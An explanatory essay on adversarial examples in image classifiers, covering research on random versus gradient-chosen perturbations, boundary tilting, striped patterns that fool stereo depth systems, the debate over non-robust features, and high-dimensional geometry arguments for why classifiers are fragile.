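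In *How adversarial attacks can disrupt seemingly stable accurate classifiers* (2024), Sutton, Zhou and colleagues made the comparison image by image. They used gradients to find a small perturbation that fooled the network, then tried 2,000 random perturbations up to 2, 5 or 10 times as long. The last three columns of the table give the share of vulnerable images for which at least one random perturbation also fooled the network.

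| Test images | Vulnerable to a chosen perturbation | Random, up to 2 times as long | Random, up to 5 times | Random, up to 10 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 89.96% | 0.17% | 2.57% | 40.57% |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 53.01% | 0.09% | 13.35% | 57.43% |
| German traffic signs | 77.00% | 0.36% | 5.1% | 36.07% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 94.2% | not measured | not measured | 2.5% |

Each network in the first three rows had to distinguish only two classes, and the figures are medians over several pairs of classes. In one example, the noise made an aeroplane hard for a person to see, but the network still classified the picture correctly.

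Sutton and colleagues also proved a limit on what random noise can find. Suppose the decision boundary near an image is flat and lies at a distance d. If a random perturbation comes from a ball of radius r around the image, the chance that it crosses the boundary is at most

½ × (1 − d²/r²)^(n/2)

In a network with 3,072 inputs, a random perturbation spreads its length over 3,072 independent directions, only one of which leads straight to the boundary. Even if the perturbation is ten times as long as the distance to the boundary, its chance of crossing is at most about 1 in 10 million. Trying 2,000 random perturbations on each image should therefore reveal no more than about 0.02% of the vulnerable images.

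The measured figure for CIFAR-10 was 40.57%, so a flat boundary at the measured distance describes these networks poorly. Their boundaries may curve towards the image in places, or the gradient search may have missed shorter perturbations. The practical conclusion still holds, since most of the vulnerable CIFAR-10 images kept their classification under all 2,000 perturbations at up to ten times the length.

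Adding noise during training helps little, for the same reason. When Goodfellow and colleagues randomly added or subtracted ε at every pixel during training, the network misclassified 86.2% of adversarial examples, compared with 89.4% without the noise. Sutton and colleagues found that training with even large random perturbations did not make CIFAR-10 networks much less vulnerable, and considerably reduced their accuracy on ordinary images.

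### Is linearity enough?

Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, argue that the linear explanation leaves out the size of the original score. More pixels allow a larger total change in the score, but if the extra pixels have similar values and weights, the original score grows in proportion. They enlarged images of 3s and 7s from 28 by 28 pixels to 200 by 200 and trained a linear classifier on each version. The larger images had 51 times as many pixels, yet making either classifier get 99% of the digits wrong took a change of about 0.16 of the pixel range, on average.

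The cat example made a hidden assumption of this kind by setting the score at 1.0. If the inputs averaged 0.5 and all the weights were +0.02, their contributions would add up to 30.7. Without a constant b to offset that total, a shift of 1.93 would not change the answer. The score can be as small as 1.0 because most of the positive and negative contributions cancel out, and the classifier is fragile because its score is so small compared with those contributions.

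Tanay and Griffin constructed a task in which this does not happen. Each image was 100 by 100 pixels, with random static in the left half. The right half was entirely black in one class and entirely white in the other. A linear classifier learned to ignore the left half and weight the right-half pixels about equally. Moving an image to the decision boundary means turning its whole right half grey, which changes each of those pixels by half its range. Changing each pixel by 8/255 of its range covers only about 6% of that distance. The classifier is linear and has 10,000 inputs, but it has no adversarial examples in the usual sense, because an image on its boundary also looks halfway between the classes to a person.

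An alternative explanation is boundary tilting. Natural images vary a lot in some directions of input space and hardly at all in others, and a classifier's boundary can tilt along a direction of low variation without misclassifying many real images.

Suppose each example consists of two measurements. The first is about +5 for cats and −5 for dogs. The second is close to zero for both, with a standard deviation of 0.001. One classifier uses the first measurement as its score, and another uses the first plus 100 times the second. Their scores on real examples typically differ by only about 0.1, so both classify the animals correctly and have almost the same value of the cost function. But a typical cat is 5 units from the first classifier's boundary and only 5/√(1 + 100²) = 0.05 from the second's. Lowering the second measurement by slightly more than 0.05 changes the second classifier's answer.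 Ordinary test data would never reveal the problem, because a second measurement that low is 50 standard deviations from its usual value.

In Tanay and Griffin's experiments, the tilt came from overfitting, which means fitting chance patterns in the training set that do not recur in new data. They replaced 5% of the black-and-white training images with pure static, so that no rule could classify every new image correctly. They then trained one classifier to fit all the training images perfectly and another with regularisation, which here meant allowing some training errors so that the weights could be smaller.

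The regularised classifier's weights were at an angle of 3° to the line between the two classes' average images, while the other classifier's were at 87°. The other classifier had separated the images of static using tiny coincidental differences between pixels. The perturbations that fooled it were faint and looked like noise, much like those that fool deep networks, even though it was linear.

Regularisation does not always prevent this. In another experiment with 3s and 7s, Tanay and Griffin rescaled the data so that it varied equally in every direction, a common preparation known as whitening. Even with regularisation, the classifier relied heavily on directions in which the original images hardly varied. It misclassified only 1.5% of test digits, but a change of total length around 10^−18 could reverse its answers. Random noise also fooled this classifier, so it is a more extreme case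 than the usual deep network.

Tanay and Griffin therefore show that linearity alone is not sufficient. They also suggest that overfitting tilts the boundaries of deep networks in a similar way, but this is only a hypothesis. *Bridging Adversarial Robustness and Gradient Interpretability* (2019) extends it with the conjecture that adversarial training removes the tilt. The linearity and tilting explanations are partly compatible, because near-linear behaviour explains how thousands of small changes add up, and tilting explains how the boundary can be close enough for them to reach it. Neither establishes why training a deep network on real photographs puts the boundary that close.

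Overfitting also has trouble explaining transfer, in which an adversarial example made for one network fools another. Szegedy and colleagues trained two networks of the same design on separate halves of a set of handwritten digits. When they made perturbations for the first network and enlarged them to a standard deviation of 0.1, the second network's error rate was 43%, compared with 2.7% for random noise of the same size. If the perturbations worked only because the first network had overfitted its half of the data, they should not have fooled a network trained on the other half. Goodfellow and colleagues attribute transfer to different networks learning similar weights, but they acknowledge that this does not account for all the shared mistakes. Their explanation also leaves open which patterns in the data make the weights similar.

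### Stripes that change an apparent distance

Changes to physical objects can also mislead networks. *A decade of adversarial examples* (Trusov, Limonova and Arlazarov, 2025) gives examples including printed stickers, a sweatshirt that hides its wearer from a person detector, and a shadow that made a network read a speed limit of 25 as 35.

The University of Florida's *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (2026) describes how black-and-white stripes can mislead vehicles, drones and robots that judge distance with two cameras placed side by side. The closer an object is, the more its position differs between the two images, so the system looks for the shift that best matches each part of one image to the other and converts that shift into a distance.

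Repeated patterns make the match ambiguous. Suppose, for a certain pair of cameras, the distance in metres is 500 divided by the shift in pixels. A car 10 metres away then has a shift of 50 pixels. If the car has stripes that repeat every 10 pixels, shifts of 40 and 60 match the stripes just as well, but they would put the car at 12.5 and 8.3 metres.

Researchers led by Sara Rampazzi projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a vehicle. An autonomous vehicle's perception system then underestimated the distance to part of the first vehicle by enough to trigger an automatic response such as braking. A fence or a row of evenly spaced objects can cause the same kind of error without any attacker. But repetition alone is not always enough. *DepthVanish* (2025) describes a test in which a patch with a simple repeated pattern was 7 metres away and the estimated distance was 7.1 metres.

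Unlike the perturbation that made a network label a panda as a gibbon, the stripes are plainly visible, and an attacker can design them without a gradient. They mislead traditional depth algorithms as well as AI models, so the weakness does not depend on training with a cost function. Several shifts fit the stripes equally well, whereas the altered panda photograph still contains everything a person needs to recognise the animal. Rampazzi's team therefore changed the traditional algorithms to recognise repeated patterns and avoid choosing a wrong match. They also modified the AI models to respond differently to such patterns, rather than simply training them on more striped images.

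## Do small perturbations exploit real patterns in the data or faults in the network?

If separately trained networks make the same mistakes, the cause may be in the data. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) proposed in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that photographs contain faint patterns that people do not notice but that predict the label. Standard training makes networks rely on these patterns, and a small perturbation can reverse them.

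Alternatively, a perturbation might exploit a fault in one network, such as a stretch of decision boundary that overfitting has misplaced. If a perturbation contains a pattern that predicts the label, a second network should be able to learn that pattern from it and use it on ordinary photographs, whereas the second network should learn nothing useful from a perturbation that only exploits a fault in the first.

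### Usefulness with and without an adversary

Ilyas and colleagues give their definitions for a task with two classes, where the label y is +1 or −1. A feature f turns an input x into a number, scaled so that it has a mean of zero and a variance of one over the training distribution. Its usefulness is its correlation with the label:

usefulness of f = average of y × f(x)

This is positive if f tends to be positive for one class and negative for the other. The robust usefulness is the same average after an adversary has chosen the worst perturbation δ for each input:

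robust usefulness of f = average of the smallest y × f(x + δ) within the budget

A feature is robust if its robust usefulness is positive. A useful but non-robust feature has positive usefulness but negative robust usefulness, so it points to the wrong class on perturbed inputs.

Suppose a classifier multiplies each feature by a weight and adds the results. The simplest cost that rewards correct answers is the average of −y × score. If the two classes are equally common, this works out as

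cost = −(w₁ × usefulness of f₁ + w₂ × usefulness of f₂ + …)

This formula does not include robust usefulness. Two features with a usefulness of 0.5 lower the cost equally, even if a perturbation can reduce the usefulness of one only to 0.45 but that of the other to −0.5. Cross-entropy has a more complicated formula, but it also depends only on the features' values for unperturbed inputs. Standard training therefore does not favor the robust feature.

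### Ten thousand weak clues

A year earlier, in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) constructed a task in which the most accurate classifier has to be fragile. In one version, each example has 10,000 inputs and a label of +1 or −1. Every input comes from a normal distribution with a variance of 1 and a mean of 0.03 times the label, so the sign of any single input matches the label only 51.2% of the time.

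The sum of all 10,000 inputs, by contrast, has the same sign as the label 99.87% of the time. Its mean is 300 times the label, and its standard deviation is only 100, because the variances of the independent inputs add up to 10,000. The sum therefore has the wrong sign only if it lands more than three standard deviations from its mean, on the side toward zero.

Now an adversary shifts every input by 0.06 against the label. This changes each input's mean from 0.03 to −0.03 times the label, and the sum's mean from 300 to −300 times the label. The sum is now right only 0.13% of the time, although each input has moved by only 6% of its standard deviation.

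Tsipras and colleagues also gave each example one strong input, which equals the label with a probability of, say, 95% and has the opposite sign otherwise. A shift of 0.06 barely affects it. The definitions above give these values for the two features:

| Feature | Accuracy | Usefulness | Robust usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of the 10,000 weak inputs (rescaled) | 99.87% | 0.95 | −0.95 |
| The strong input | 95% | 0.90 | 0.84 |

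No classifier can do very well on both ordinary and perturbed examples here. Suppose the strong input is +1 but the weak inputs lean negative. Among ordinary examples, this nearly always means that the label is −1 and the strong input is wrong, as it is for 5% of examples labelled −1. But an adversary can produce the same combination from 95% of the examples labelled +1. A classifier that answers −1 is therefore right on nearly all the ordinary examples with this combination and wrong on the perturbed ones. For each percentage point of ordinary accuracy it loses, a classifier can gain at most 19 points of robust accuracy. One that is right on 99% of ordinary examples has a robust accuracy of at most 19%, while one that uses only the strong input scores 95% on both.

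Overfitting cannot be the cause, and more data would not help, because even the best possible classifier for ordinary examples is fragile. The task also suggests why adversarial examples transfer. Two classifiers trained on separate samples will both rely on the weak inputs, so the same shift fools both.

However, Tsipras and colleagues designed the task to have this property. People recognise most photographs accurately and are not fooled by tiny changes, so photographs must contain robust evidence about their labels. We need an experiment to find out whether they also contain weak clues that networks add up.

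### Learning from images with the wrong labels

Ilyas and colleagues tested this with CIFAR-10 as follows:

1. Train a network on the original images in the standard way.
2. Choose a target class for each training image. In one version the choice is random. In the other it is always the next class on the CIFAR-10 list, so the target for every cat is "deer" and the target for every dog is "frog".
3. Use PGD to find a perturbation, with an L2 length of at most 0.5, that makes the network assign the image to its target class.
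4. Label the perturbed image with the target class.
5. Train a new network from scratch on the perturbed images and their new labels.
6. Test the new network on unaltered photographs with correct labels.

To a person, the new training set looks like ordinary photographs with the wrong labels. The researchers also ran the experiment on part of ImageNet, with its classes merged into nine broad groups such as dogs, birds and insects. The table shows accuracy on the unaltered test photographs.

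| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Part of ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images, correct labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed towards a random class, labelled as that class | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed towards the next class, labelled as that class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Guessing would score 10% on CIFAR-10. The next-class result is more informative, despite its lower accuracy. Every training image that looked like a cat had the label "deer", so a network that learned from what people can see would call real cats deer and score close to zero. The new network gave the correct class for 43.7% of the test images and the next class for only 16.2%, so it had learned more from the perturbations than from the visible content of the images.

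As a check, Ilyas and colleagues made the perturbations with an adversarially trained network, which should rely little on non-robust features. This time the new network gave the correct class for 5.8% of the test images and the next class for 65.5%. Because the perturbations contained no useful patterns, it had learned to match the visible content to the wrong labels.

A decision boundary can tilt because tilting makes it more accurate, as well as through overfitting, the cause Tanay and Griffin proposed. Suppose one measurement averages +1 for cats and −1 for dogs, with a standard deviation of 1. Another averages +0.01 for cats and −0.01 for dogs, with a standard deviation of 0.005. A classifier that uses only the larger measurement is right 84% of the time. The best linear classifier uses both, gives the small measurement 400 times as much weight, and is right 98.7% of the time. But a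 typical cat is only 0.0125 from its boundary, compared with 1 for the classifier that uses only the larger measurement. Ilyas and colleagues analyse a general version of this case and trace the fragility to a mismatch between two ways of measuring distance. A change of 0.02 in the small measurement is tiny by the adversary's measure, but it equals the difference in that measurement between an average cat and an average dog.

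### Removing the fragile patterns

If non-robust features make networks fragile, standard training on images without them should produce a more robust network. Nobody can list these features and delete them, so Ilyas and colleagues used an adversarially trained network to filter them out. For each training image, they recorded the numbers in the network's last layer before the output, from which it computes its class scores. They then altered a different, randomly chosen training image by gradient descent until the network produced nearly the same numbers for it. They gave the altered image the label of the image whose numbers it now matched.

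Any other pattern left over from the randomly chosen image should be unrelated to the new label. The researchers called the result a robustified dataset. They made a comparison dataset the same way, but with a standard network as the filter. The table shows how networks trained on each dataset did on the original CIFAR-10 test images. The two budgets are measured in the L2 norm.

| Training | Unaltered images | Budget of 0.25 | Budget of 0.5 |
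|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, original images | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| Standard, comparison dataset | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |
| Standard, robustified dataset | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Adversarial, original images | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |

Standard training on the robustified images raised robust accuracy at the smaller budget from 4.49% to 48.20%. The same procedure produced a much more robust network when the images changed, so fragility is not an inevitable result of gradient descent or of a particular network design. But the new network recovered only part of the filter network's robustness, so either some non-robust features survived the filter or the data were not the only cause of fragility.

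### Leaked cues and private faults

In August 2019 the journal *Distill* published several replies. Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, asked whether the perturbations contained traces of robust features, enough for a new network to learn from without using hidden patterns.

This can happen when the target classes are random. Suppose a robust feature is +1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and a perturbation can change it by at most 0.1. Cats with the new label "cat" move up to 1.1, and dogs with the new label "cat" move up to −0.9, so the images labelled "cat" average 0.1. The images labelled "dog" average −0.1. A network could learn the correct rule from this small difference. If all the labels are swapped instead, the images labelled "cat" are all dogs and average −0.9, so a network that used this feature would learn the reverse of the correct rule.

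Goh measured the leak with a linear classifier that could use only ten features known to be robust. Trained on the randomly labelled images, it classified 23.5% of the real CIFAR-10 test images correctly, compared with the 10% expected from guessing. More complex robust features could have leaked more. Goh compared the 23.5% with a total accuracy of 88%, but Ilyas and colleagues report 63.3% for CIFAR-10, so the leak may account for a larger share of the accuracy than Goh's comparison suggests. On the next-class images, the same kind of classifier scored 6.81%, worse than guessing. Goh therefore found no leak in that version and thought it plausible that non-robust features explained most of its result.

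In a separate comment, *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features* (2019), Goh found a flaw in the formal definition. A mixture of a robust, useful feature and a fragile, useless one meets the definition of a useful, non-robust feature. The tilted classifier from the previous section, which adds 100 times a meaningless measurement to an informative one, is such a mixture. In *Discussion and Author Responses* (2019), their joint reply to the comments, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues accepted this criticism but pointed out that such mixtures cannot explain the next-class result. A perturbation would reverse only the useless part of the mixture, so a new network would learn nothing that helped it with real photographs.

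Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, showed that perturbations do not need to contain useful patterns. A standard search for a perturbation that makes a network classify a dog as an aeroplane may make the picture bluer, because aeroplanes often appear against the sky. To find perturbations without such hints, Nakkiran trained ten more networks on the same task. At each step, his search lowered both the attacked network's cost for the wrong class and the ten other networks' average cost for the right class, so it favoured perturbations that fooled only the attacked network.

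The next table compares the two searches at a budget of 8/255. The middle column shows how often the perturbation made a newly trained network, not used in the search, give the same wrong answer. The last column shows the results when Nakkiran repeated the next-class experiment with each type of perturbation.

| Search | Fools the attacked network | Fools a new network | Accuracy after training on the mislabelled images |
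|---|---|---|---|
| Standard PGD | 99.6% | 52.1% | 23.7% |
| Nakkiran's version | 98.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% |

The network in the bottom right of the table had learned the visible content instead, and gave the next class for 75.9% of test images. Nakkiran's perturbations therefore worked almost every time on the attacked network, but they barely transferred to other networks, and a new network trained on them learned almost nothing about real photographs. He also built a toy dataset of black and white squares on which a network became fragile although the data contained no fragile pattern.

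Even with standard PGD, the new network in Nakkiran's replication predicted the next class more often (40.4%) than the correct one (23.7%). Ilyas and colleagues had found the reverse, but they measured the size of perturbations differently and set a smaller limit on it. The balance between hidden patterns and visible content therefore depends on how the perturbations are made.

Engstrom and colleagues replied that they had meant to claim only that some adversarial examples exploit useful features, although the title of their original paper suggests that all do. They had concluded that removing faults from networks would therefore not be enough to remove the fragility. They also argued that Nakkiran's result supported their explanation of transfer, because the perturbations that did not transfer were also the ones a new network could not learn from.

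Ilyas and colleagues already had some evidence for this link. They had trained five network designs on the next-class images, and the designs that learned most from these images were also fooled most often by the original perturbations. One would expect this if both results depend on how readily a design picks up the same hidden patterns. Nakkiran's perturbations fitted the same trend when the team added them to the comparison.

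In another reply, Eric Wallace described the mislabelled-image result as a form of distillation, in which one network learns from another. The perturbations and their labels come from a network trained on correct labels, so they can transfer some of what it learned to the new network. Engstrom and colleagues largely agreed, but said this is consistent with their hypothesis, because the new network can become accurate on real photographs only if what it learns from the first is useful for classifying them.

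Someone could therefore sabotage a network without changing any labels. Nakkiran pointed out that if every training photograph of a cat contains a faint "deer" pattern but keeps the label "cat", a network will learn to associate the deer pattern with cats. He calculated from the original experiment's figures that if every class contained the next class's pattern in this way, the network would label 43.7% of ordinary photographs as the previous class on the list, for example calling deer cats.

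### How useful are the hidden patterns?

The original experiments used images of everyday objects and animals. In *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images*, Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026) repeated the mislabelled-image experiment on five sets of medical images. The new network reached 59.24% accuracy on tissue slides and 81.62% on chest X-rays for detecting pneumonia, compared with 11% and 50% for guessing. However, the researchers chose the target classes at random, so leaked robust cues may account for some of this accuracy.

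They also compared standard networks with adversarially trained ones, which rely less on non-robust features. For the tissue slides, adversarial training lowered accuracy on ordinary test images from 88.55% to 76.08%. When the researchers blurred the images, added noise or changed the contrast, the adversarially trained network did much better, averaging 45.78% accuracy against the standard network's 24.89%. The same was true for four of the five datasets. The non-robust features therefore seem to behave much like shortcuts. The evidence is indirect, because adversarial training may change other things about a network, and the altered images were artificial.

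Non-robust features may sometimes mislead a network even in unaltered images. *Natural Jammers* (2026) identifies a set of ordinary test images on which adversarially trained networks do better than standard ones, and attributes the difference to non-robust features in the images.

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) questioned whether a pattern is useful just because it predicts a label. If someone stamped the same meaningless mark on every picture of a cat and no others, the mark would predict the label perfectly despite having nothing to do with cats. The researchers argued that a useful feature should also help networks that learn in other ways.

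They therefore trained networks by three methods that do not use labels: representing two altered versions of the same picture in a similar way, filling in hidden parts of a picture, and removing added noise. After each kind of training, they added a simple linear classifier and measured how well it identified the objects. A score of 1 means that training on the filtered images worked as well as training on the originals.

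On CIFAR-10, images filtered to keep robust features scored at least 0.791 with every training method, while images filtered to keep non-robust features scored as low as 0.307. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts tied to one way of training. They also found that adversarial examples transferred well between different network designs trained with labels, but poorly between networks of the same design trained by different methods.

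These results limit the original claim but don't refute it. Ilyas and colleagues defined usefulness as correlation with the label, and Li and colleagues do not dispute that non-robust features have it. A method that trains without labels is also less likely to pick out a faint pattern, since the pattern explains very little of how a picture looks. But the results show that whether a network learns the hidden patterns depends on its training objective, not just on their presence in the data.

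### How often does each kind occur?

Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, tried to measure how often perturbations exploit features of the data and how often they exploit faults in the network. For each attacked network, they trained four more with the same design and data but different random seeds. They count a perturbation as exploiting a feature of the data if it changes the average output of those four about as much as replacing the image with a real one from the target class would. If the average output hardly changes, they count the perturbation as exploiting a fault in the attacked network, which they call an adversarial bug.

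The next table shows the CIFAR-10 results. The columns headed "faults" give the share of successful perturbations that changed the four networks' average answer by less than a tenth of the change expected from a real image of the target class.

| Budget | Standard training: robust accuracy | Standard training: faults | Adversarial training: robust accuracy | Adversarial training: faults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
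| 1/255 | 66.5% | 64.3% | – | – |
| 3/255 | 3.7% | 39.6% | – | – |
| 5/255 | 0.7% | 14.5% | 78.8% | 42.8% |
| 8/255 | 0.7% | 0.2% | 61.6% | 36.6% |
| 16/255 | – | – | 14.2% | 24.5% |
| 32/255 | – | – | 1.4% | 3.5% |

The smallest perturbations that fool a standard network mostly exploit its faults, while nearly all perturbations at the usual size limit of 8/255 exploit features it shares with the other networks. Reversing a shared feature seems to take a larger change, but once the limit allows such changes, the gradient leads the search to them. Adversarial training makes both kinds of perturbation harder to find.

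These figures cover only what a standard search finds, so they can miss faults that exist. Nakkiran's search worked 98.6% of the time at 8/255, the budget at which Crawford and colleagues counted almost no faults. The faults are still there at that budget, but a standard search can succeed without using them. The measure also assumes that any weakness the networks share comes from the data. All five networks had the same design and training method, so the measure would count a weakness caused by the design as a feature of the data.

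Crawford and colleagues found further support for the distinction when they flipped, cropped, rotated and recoloured perturbed images in the same ways they had altered images during training. Standard adversarial examples kept their wrong label 95.1% of the time, while images perturbed to exploit faults kept theirs only 3.9% of the time, and the network usually went back to classifying those images correctly.

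The researchers also tried sharpness-aware minimisation, a training method that looks for weights whose cost stays low when the weights change slightly. At a budget of 3/255, it reduced the share of faults from 39.6% to 16.2%. But the average L2 length of the change needed to reverse a shared feature stayed almost the same, at 0.38, compared with 1.61 after adversarial training. This suggests that the faults and the ease of reversing shared features have different causes.

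Crawford and colleagues also explain why training on the robustified dataset made a network only partly robust. In their replication, this network's robust accuracy was 42.2% at a perturbation size of 3/255, compared with 83.2% for the adversarially trained network. At 8/255, the figures were 2.0% and 61.6%. Li and colleagues had found a similar weakness using AutoAttack, which combines several strong searches for adversarial inputs, and concluded that robust features in the data are not enough to make a network robust.

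At 8/255, over 90% of the successful perturbations also affected the other networks trained on the robustified images, which suggests that faults in the new network do not account for this gap. When the researchers used one of these networks as a filter to make another dataset, the pictures resembled those from a standard network, so non-robust features had evidently returned. Their explanation is that a robust feature can consist of many non-robust ones. A network trained on robustified images can still learn these, so changing the images does not fully determine which features it will use.

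### Regularities or artefacts?

The two sides now agree on more than the titles of their papers suggest. Other researchers have reproduced the mislabelled-image experiment, and its critics accept that standard adversarial examples can contain patterns that help a network classify ordinary photographs. Networks that learn the same patterns tend to make the same mistakes, which at least partly explains transfer. Ilyas and colleagues accept that some perturbations exploit only a fault in one network. The two sides still disagree about whether the hidden patterns are real properties of the things in the photographs.

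The philosopher Cameron Buckner suggests in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) that some non-robust features may be artefacts rather than signal or noise. Artefacts are regular patterns that arise from the interaction between an instrument and the world. For example, a lens flare in a photograph shows where the light was coming from, though there was no flare in the scene. Buckner used to cycle through a forest in Germany where sunlight flickering through the trees set off migraines with visual disturbances. For him, at that time, the disturbances perfectly predicted that he was in that forest on a sunny day, but they were not a property of the forest.

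An artefact can still be good evidence once people understand where it comes from. The pitch of a train's horn seems to drop as the train passes, even though the horn itself doesn't change, and weather forecasters use the same effect to measure how fast a storm is approaching. In a later version of the argument, Buckner therefore recommends finding out which network designs and training choices produce which features before deciding whether to rely on those features.

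A pattern isn't necessarily an artefact just because people cannot see it. Many birds have a fourth type of colour receptor and can see contrasts in plumage that most humans cannot. Buckner thinks networks may likewise detect real patterns in subjects such as protein folding, where human intuition is a poor guide.

He connects this with a puzzle from the philosopher Nelson Goodman. Call something "grue" if it is green before a certain future date or blue after it. Every emerald examined so far fits "green" and "grue" equally well, so the observations alone are not enough to decide which word to use in predictions. Preferring "green" requires a further reason, such as the kinds of similarity that evolution has equipped people to notice. A network trained only to lower its cost has no such evolutionary history, and the cost does not favor the features that people would choose.

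Buckner proposes two tests. The first is to apply many different methods to the same data and trust a feature more if it keeps appearing. Li and colleagues later ran a similar test, and the non-robust features did badly. The second is to intervene on the feature and see whether anything else changes. Taking migraine medicine, for example, would have stopped the visual disturbances without changing the forest. This test is harder to apply to photographs, because no edit to a picture, whether or not people can see it, changes the real animal.

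Goodfellow and colleagues' comparison of neural networks to a Potemkin village is therefore only partly right. The patterns a network uses often do predict the label. But a network can add up thousands of such patterns and be right nearly every time without representing what makes an animal a cat.

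## Would any classifier of high-dimensional inputs be this fragile?

Hidden patterns in the data and faults specific to one network depend on the data and network involved, but some researchers suspect a more general cause. A CIFAR-10 image is a point in a space of 3,072 dimensions. In such a space, almost every image can lie close to one that the classifier gets wrong, however the classifier works. If geometry alone made this unavoidable, better data and training could not prevent it.

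### Why most points lie near a boundary

On a globe of radius 1, 10% of the surface lies within 0.1 of the plane through the equator. On a sphere of the same radius in 3,072 dimensions, all but about 3 parts in 100 million of the surface lies that close. The squares of a point's 3,072 coordinates must add up to 1, so a typical coordinate is about 1/√3,072, or 0.018. A point 0.1 from the plane is therefore more than five times as far from it as a typical point.

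Any direction can serve as "up", so the same is true of every way of cutting the sphere in half. If a classifier labels one half "cat" and the other "dog", nearly every cat point is within about 0.1 of a dog point, although two random points on the sphere are typically 1.41 apart.

Bending the boundary while still dividing the sphere in half would not reduce the number of points close to it, because a hemisphere has the fewest points close to it of all regions that cover half the sphere. This fact is known as an isoperimetric inequality. Mathematicians call the crowding of points near the boundary concentration of measure.

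### From errors in noise to errors nearby

*Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) used this geometry to connect adversarial examples with the more familiar fact that image classifiers make more mistakes than people do when random noise covers a picture.

Suppose we add independent, normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of s to each pixel value of an image, and a network misclassifies 1% of the noisy copies. If the decision boundary is flat, only the part of the noise perpendicular to it affects the classification. That part also has a standard deviation of s, regardless of the number of pixels. A normal variable is more than 2.33 standard deviations above its mean 1% of the time, so the boundary must be 2.33s from the original image.

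The whole noise vector is much longer, typically s × √3,072, or about 55s, because all 3,072 changes contribute to its length. The nearest error is therefore about 24 times closer to the original than a typical noisy copy. With s = 0.1, the two distances are 0.23 and 5.54. If an image had only three inputs, a typical noise vector would be about 0.17 long, and the nearest error would be further away. For an ImageNet photograph with 150,528 inputs, the nearest error would be 167 times closer than a typical noisy copy.

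Real networks do not have flat boundaries, so Ford and colleagues checked the prediction on several CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks. For each test image, they found the noise level that caused a 1% error rate, then used PGD to look for the nearest error. For most images, PGD found an error close to the predicted distance. An adversarially trained network deviated the most, with errors farther away than they would be if its boundary were flat.

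The match was looser for individual images. In one case, noise with s = 0.08 made an ImageNet network label a panda "miniature poodle" 0.1% of the time. At that error rate, a flat boundary would be 0.246 away. PGD found that mistake at a distance of 0.189, and a different wrong answer at 0.024. A flat boundary was also a poor approximation for Sutton and colleagues' two-class networks, described earlier.

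A related theorem doesn't assume anything about the boundary's shape, but it applies to the noisy copies instead of the original image. If a network misclassifies 1% of the noisy copies, at least half of all the copies must lie within 2.33s of an error. Ford and colleagues found that five networks were close to this limit. To double the limit to 4.66s, the error rate on noisy copies would have to fall from 1% to about 1.6 in a million.

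These results make adversarial examples less mysterious, since a network that sometimes fails in heavy noise should also misclassify inputs much closer to the original picture. But the calculation takes the error rate in noise as given, so it does not explain why networks fail on noisy pictures that people can still recognise.

### Two spheres

Nobody has a formula that gives the right answer for every possible photograph, so Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) built a task that has one in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*. Each input is a point on one of two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii of 1 and 1.3, and the network has to tell which sphere the point is on.

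A network with two hidden layers was trained on 50 million points and made no mistakes on 20 million new ones. The researchers searched for adversarial examples with a version of PGD that kept each point on its own sphere, so the right answer could not change. The search still found errors. The nearest error to a random point on the inner sphere was 0.18 away on average, while the closest two of 10,000 random points were 1.25 apart. With fewer than 100 dimensions, the same search found no errors.

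Gilmer and colleagues proved that any classifier that makes some mistakes on the inner sphere has this problem. In n dimensions, the average distance to the nearest error is at most roughly

z / √n

where z is the number of standard deviations that a normal variable exceeds as often as the classifier makes mistakes. In 500 dimensions, an error rate of 1% limits the distance to about 0.10. Reducing the error rate to 1 in 10 million raises the limit only to about 0.23. The researchers trained 60 networks of three designs, and all of them came close to the limit whenever they made enough mistakes to measure.

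The theorem does not apply to a classifier that makes no mistakes. One such classifier computes a point's distance from the centre and compares it with 1.15, and no perturbation shorter than 0.15 can fool it. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) gives another way to build a robust classifier for the spheres. Training can also find a perfect solution. Gilmer and colleagues designed a network that squares its hidden units' values, which suits this task, and after training on 50 million points it had no adversarial examples.

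With only 1 million training points, the same design still made no mistakes on 20 million test points, but it did have adversarial examples. After a rotation of the input, this network computes

score = α₁z₁² + α₂z₂² + … + α₅₀₀z₅₀₀²

and answers "inner" if the score is below 1 and "outer" if it is above. To be right everywhere, every coefficient α must lie between 0.59 and 1. More than half of the trained network's coefficients were outside that range.

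In an extreme case, all 500 coefficients can be wrong and the classifier still almost perfectly accurate. Suppose 250 of them are 1.2 and the other 250 are 0.4. A random point has about half of its squared length in each group, so the errors cancel out. Its score is about 0.8 on the inner sphere and 1.35 on the outer one, and both answers are right. Fewer than 1 in 10^16 random points would be misclassified. But an adversary can undo the cancellation by moving a typical inner point by 0.26, so that three quarters of its squared length is in the first group. This raises its score to 1.0, the boundary.

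Gilmer and colleagues suggest that image classifiers may be accurate for similar reasons, without anything like a human understanding of the task. When they started training from a perfect version of the network, its average cost kept falling, but after 1,000 steps they could find adversarial examples again. Average cross-entropy can fall as the network becomes more confident on typical points, even if rare points end up on the wrong side of the boundary.

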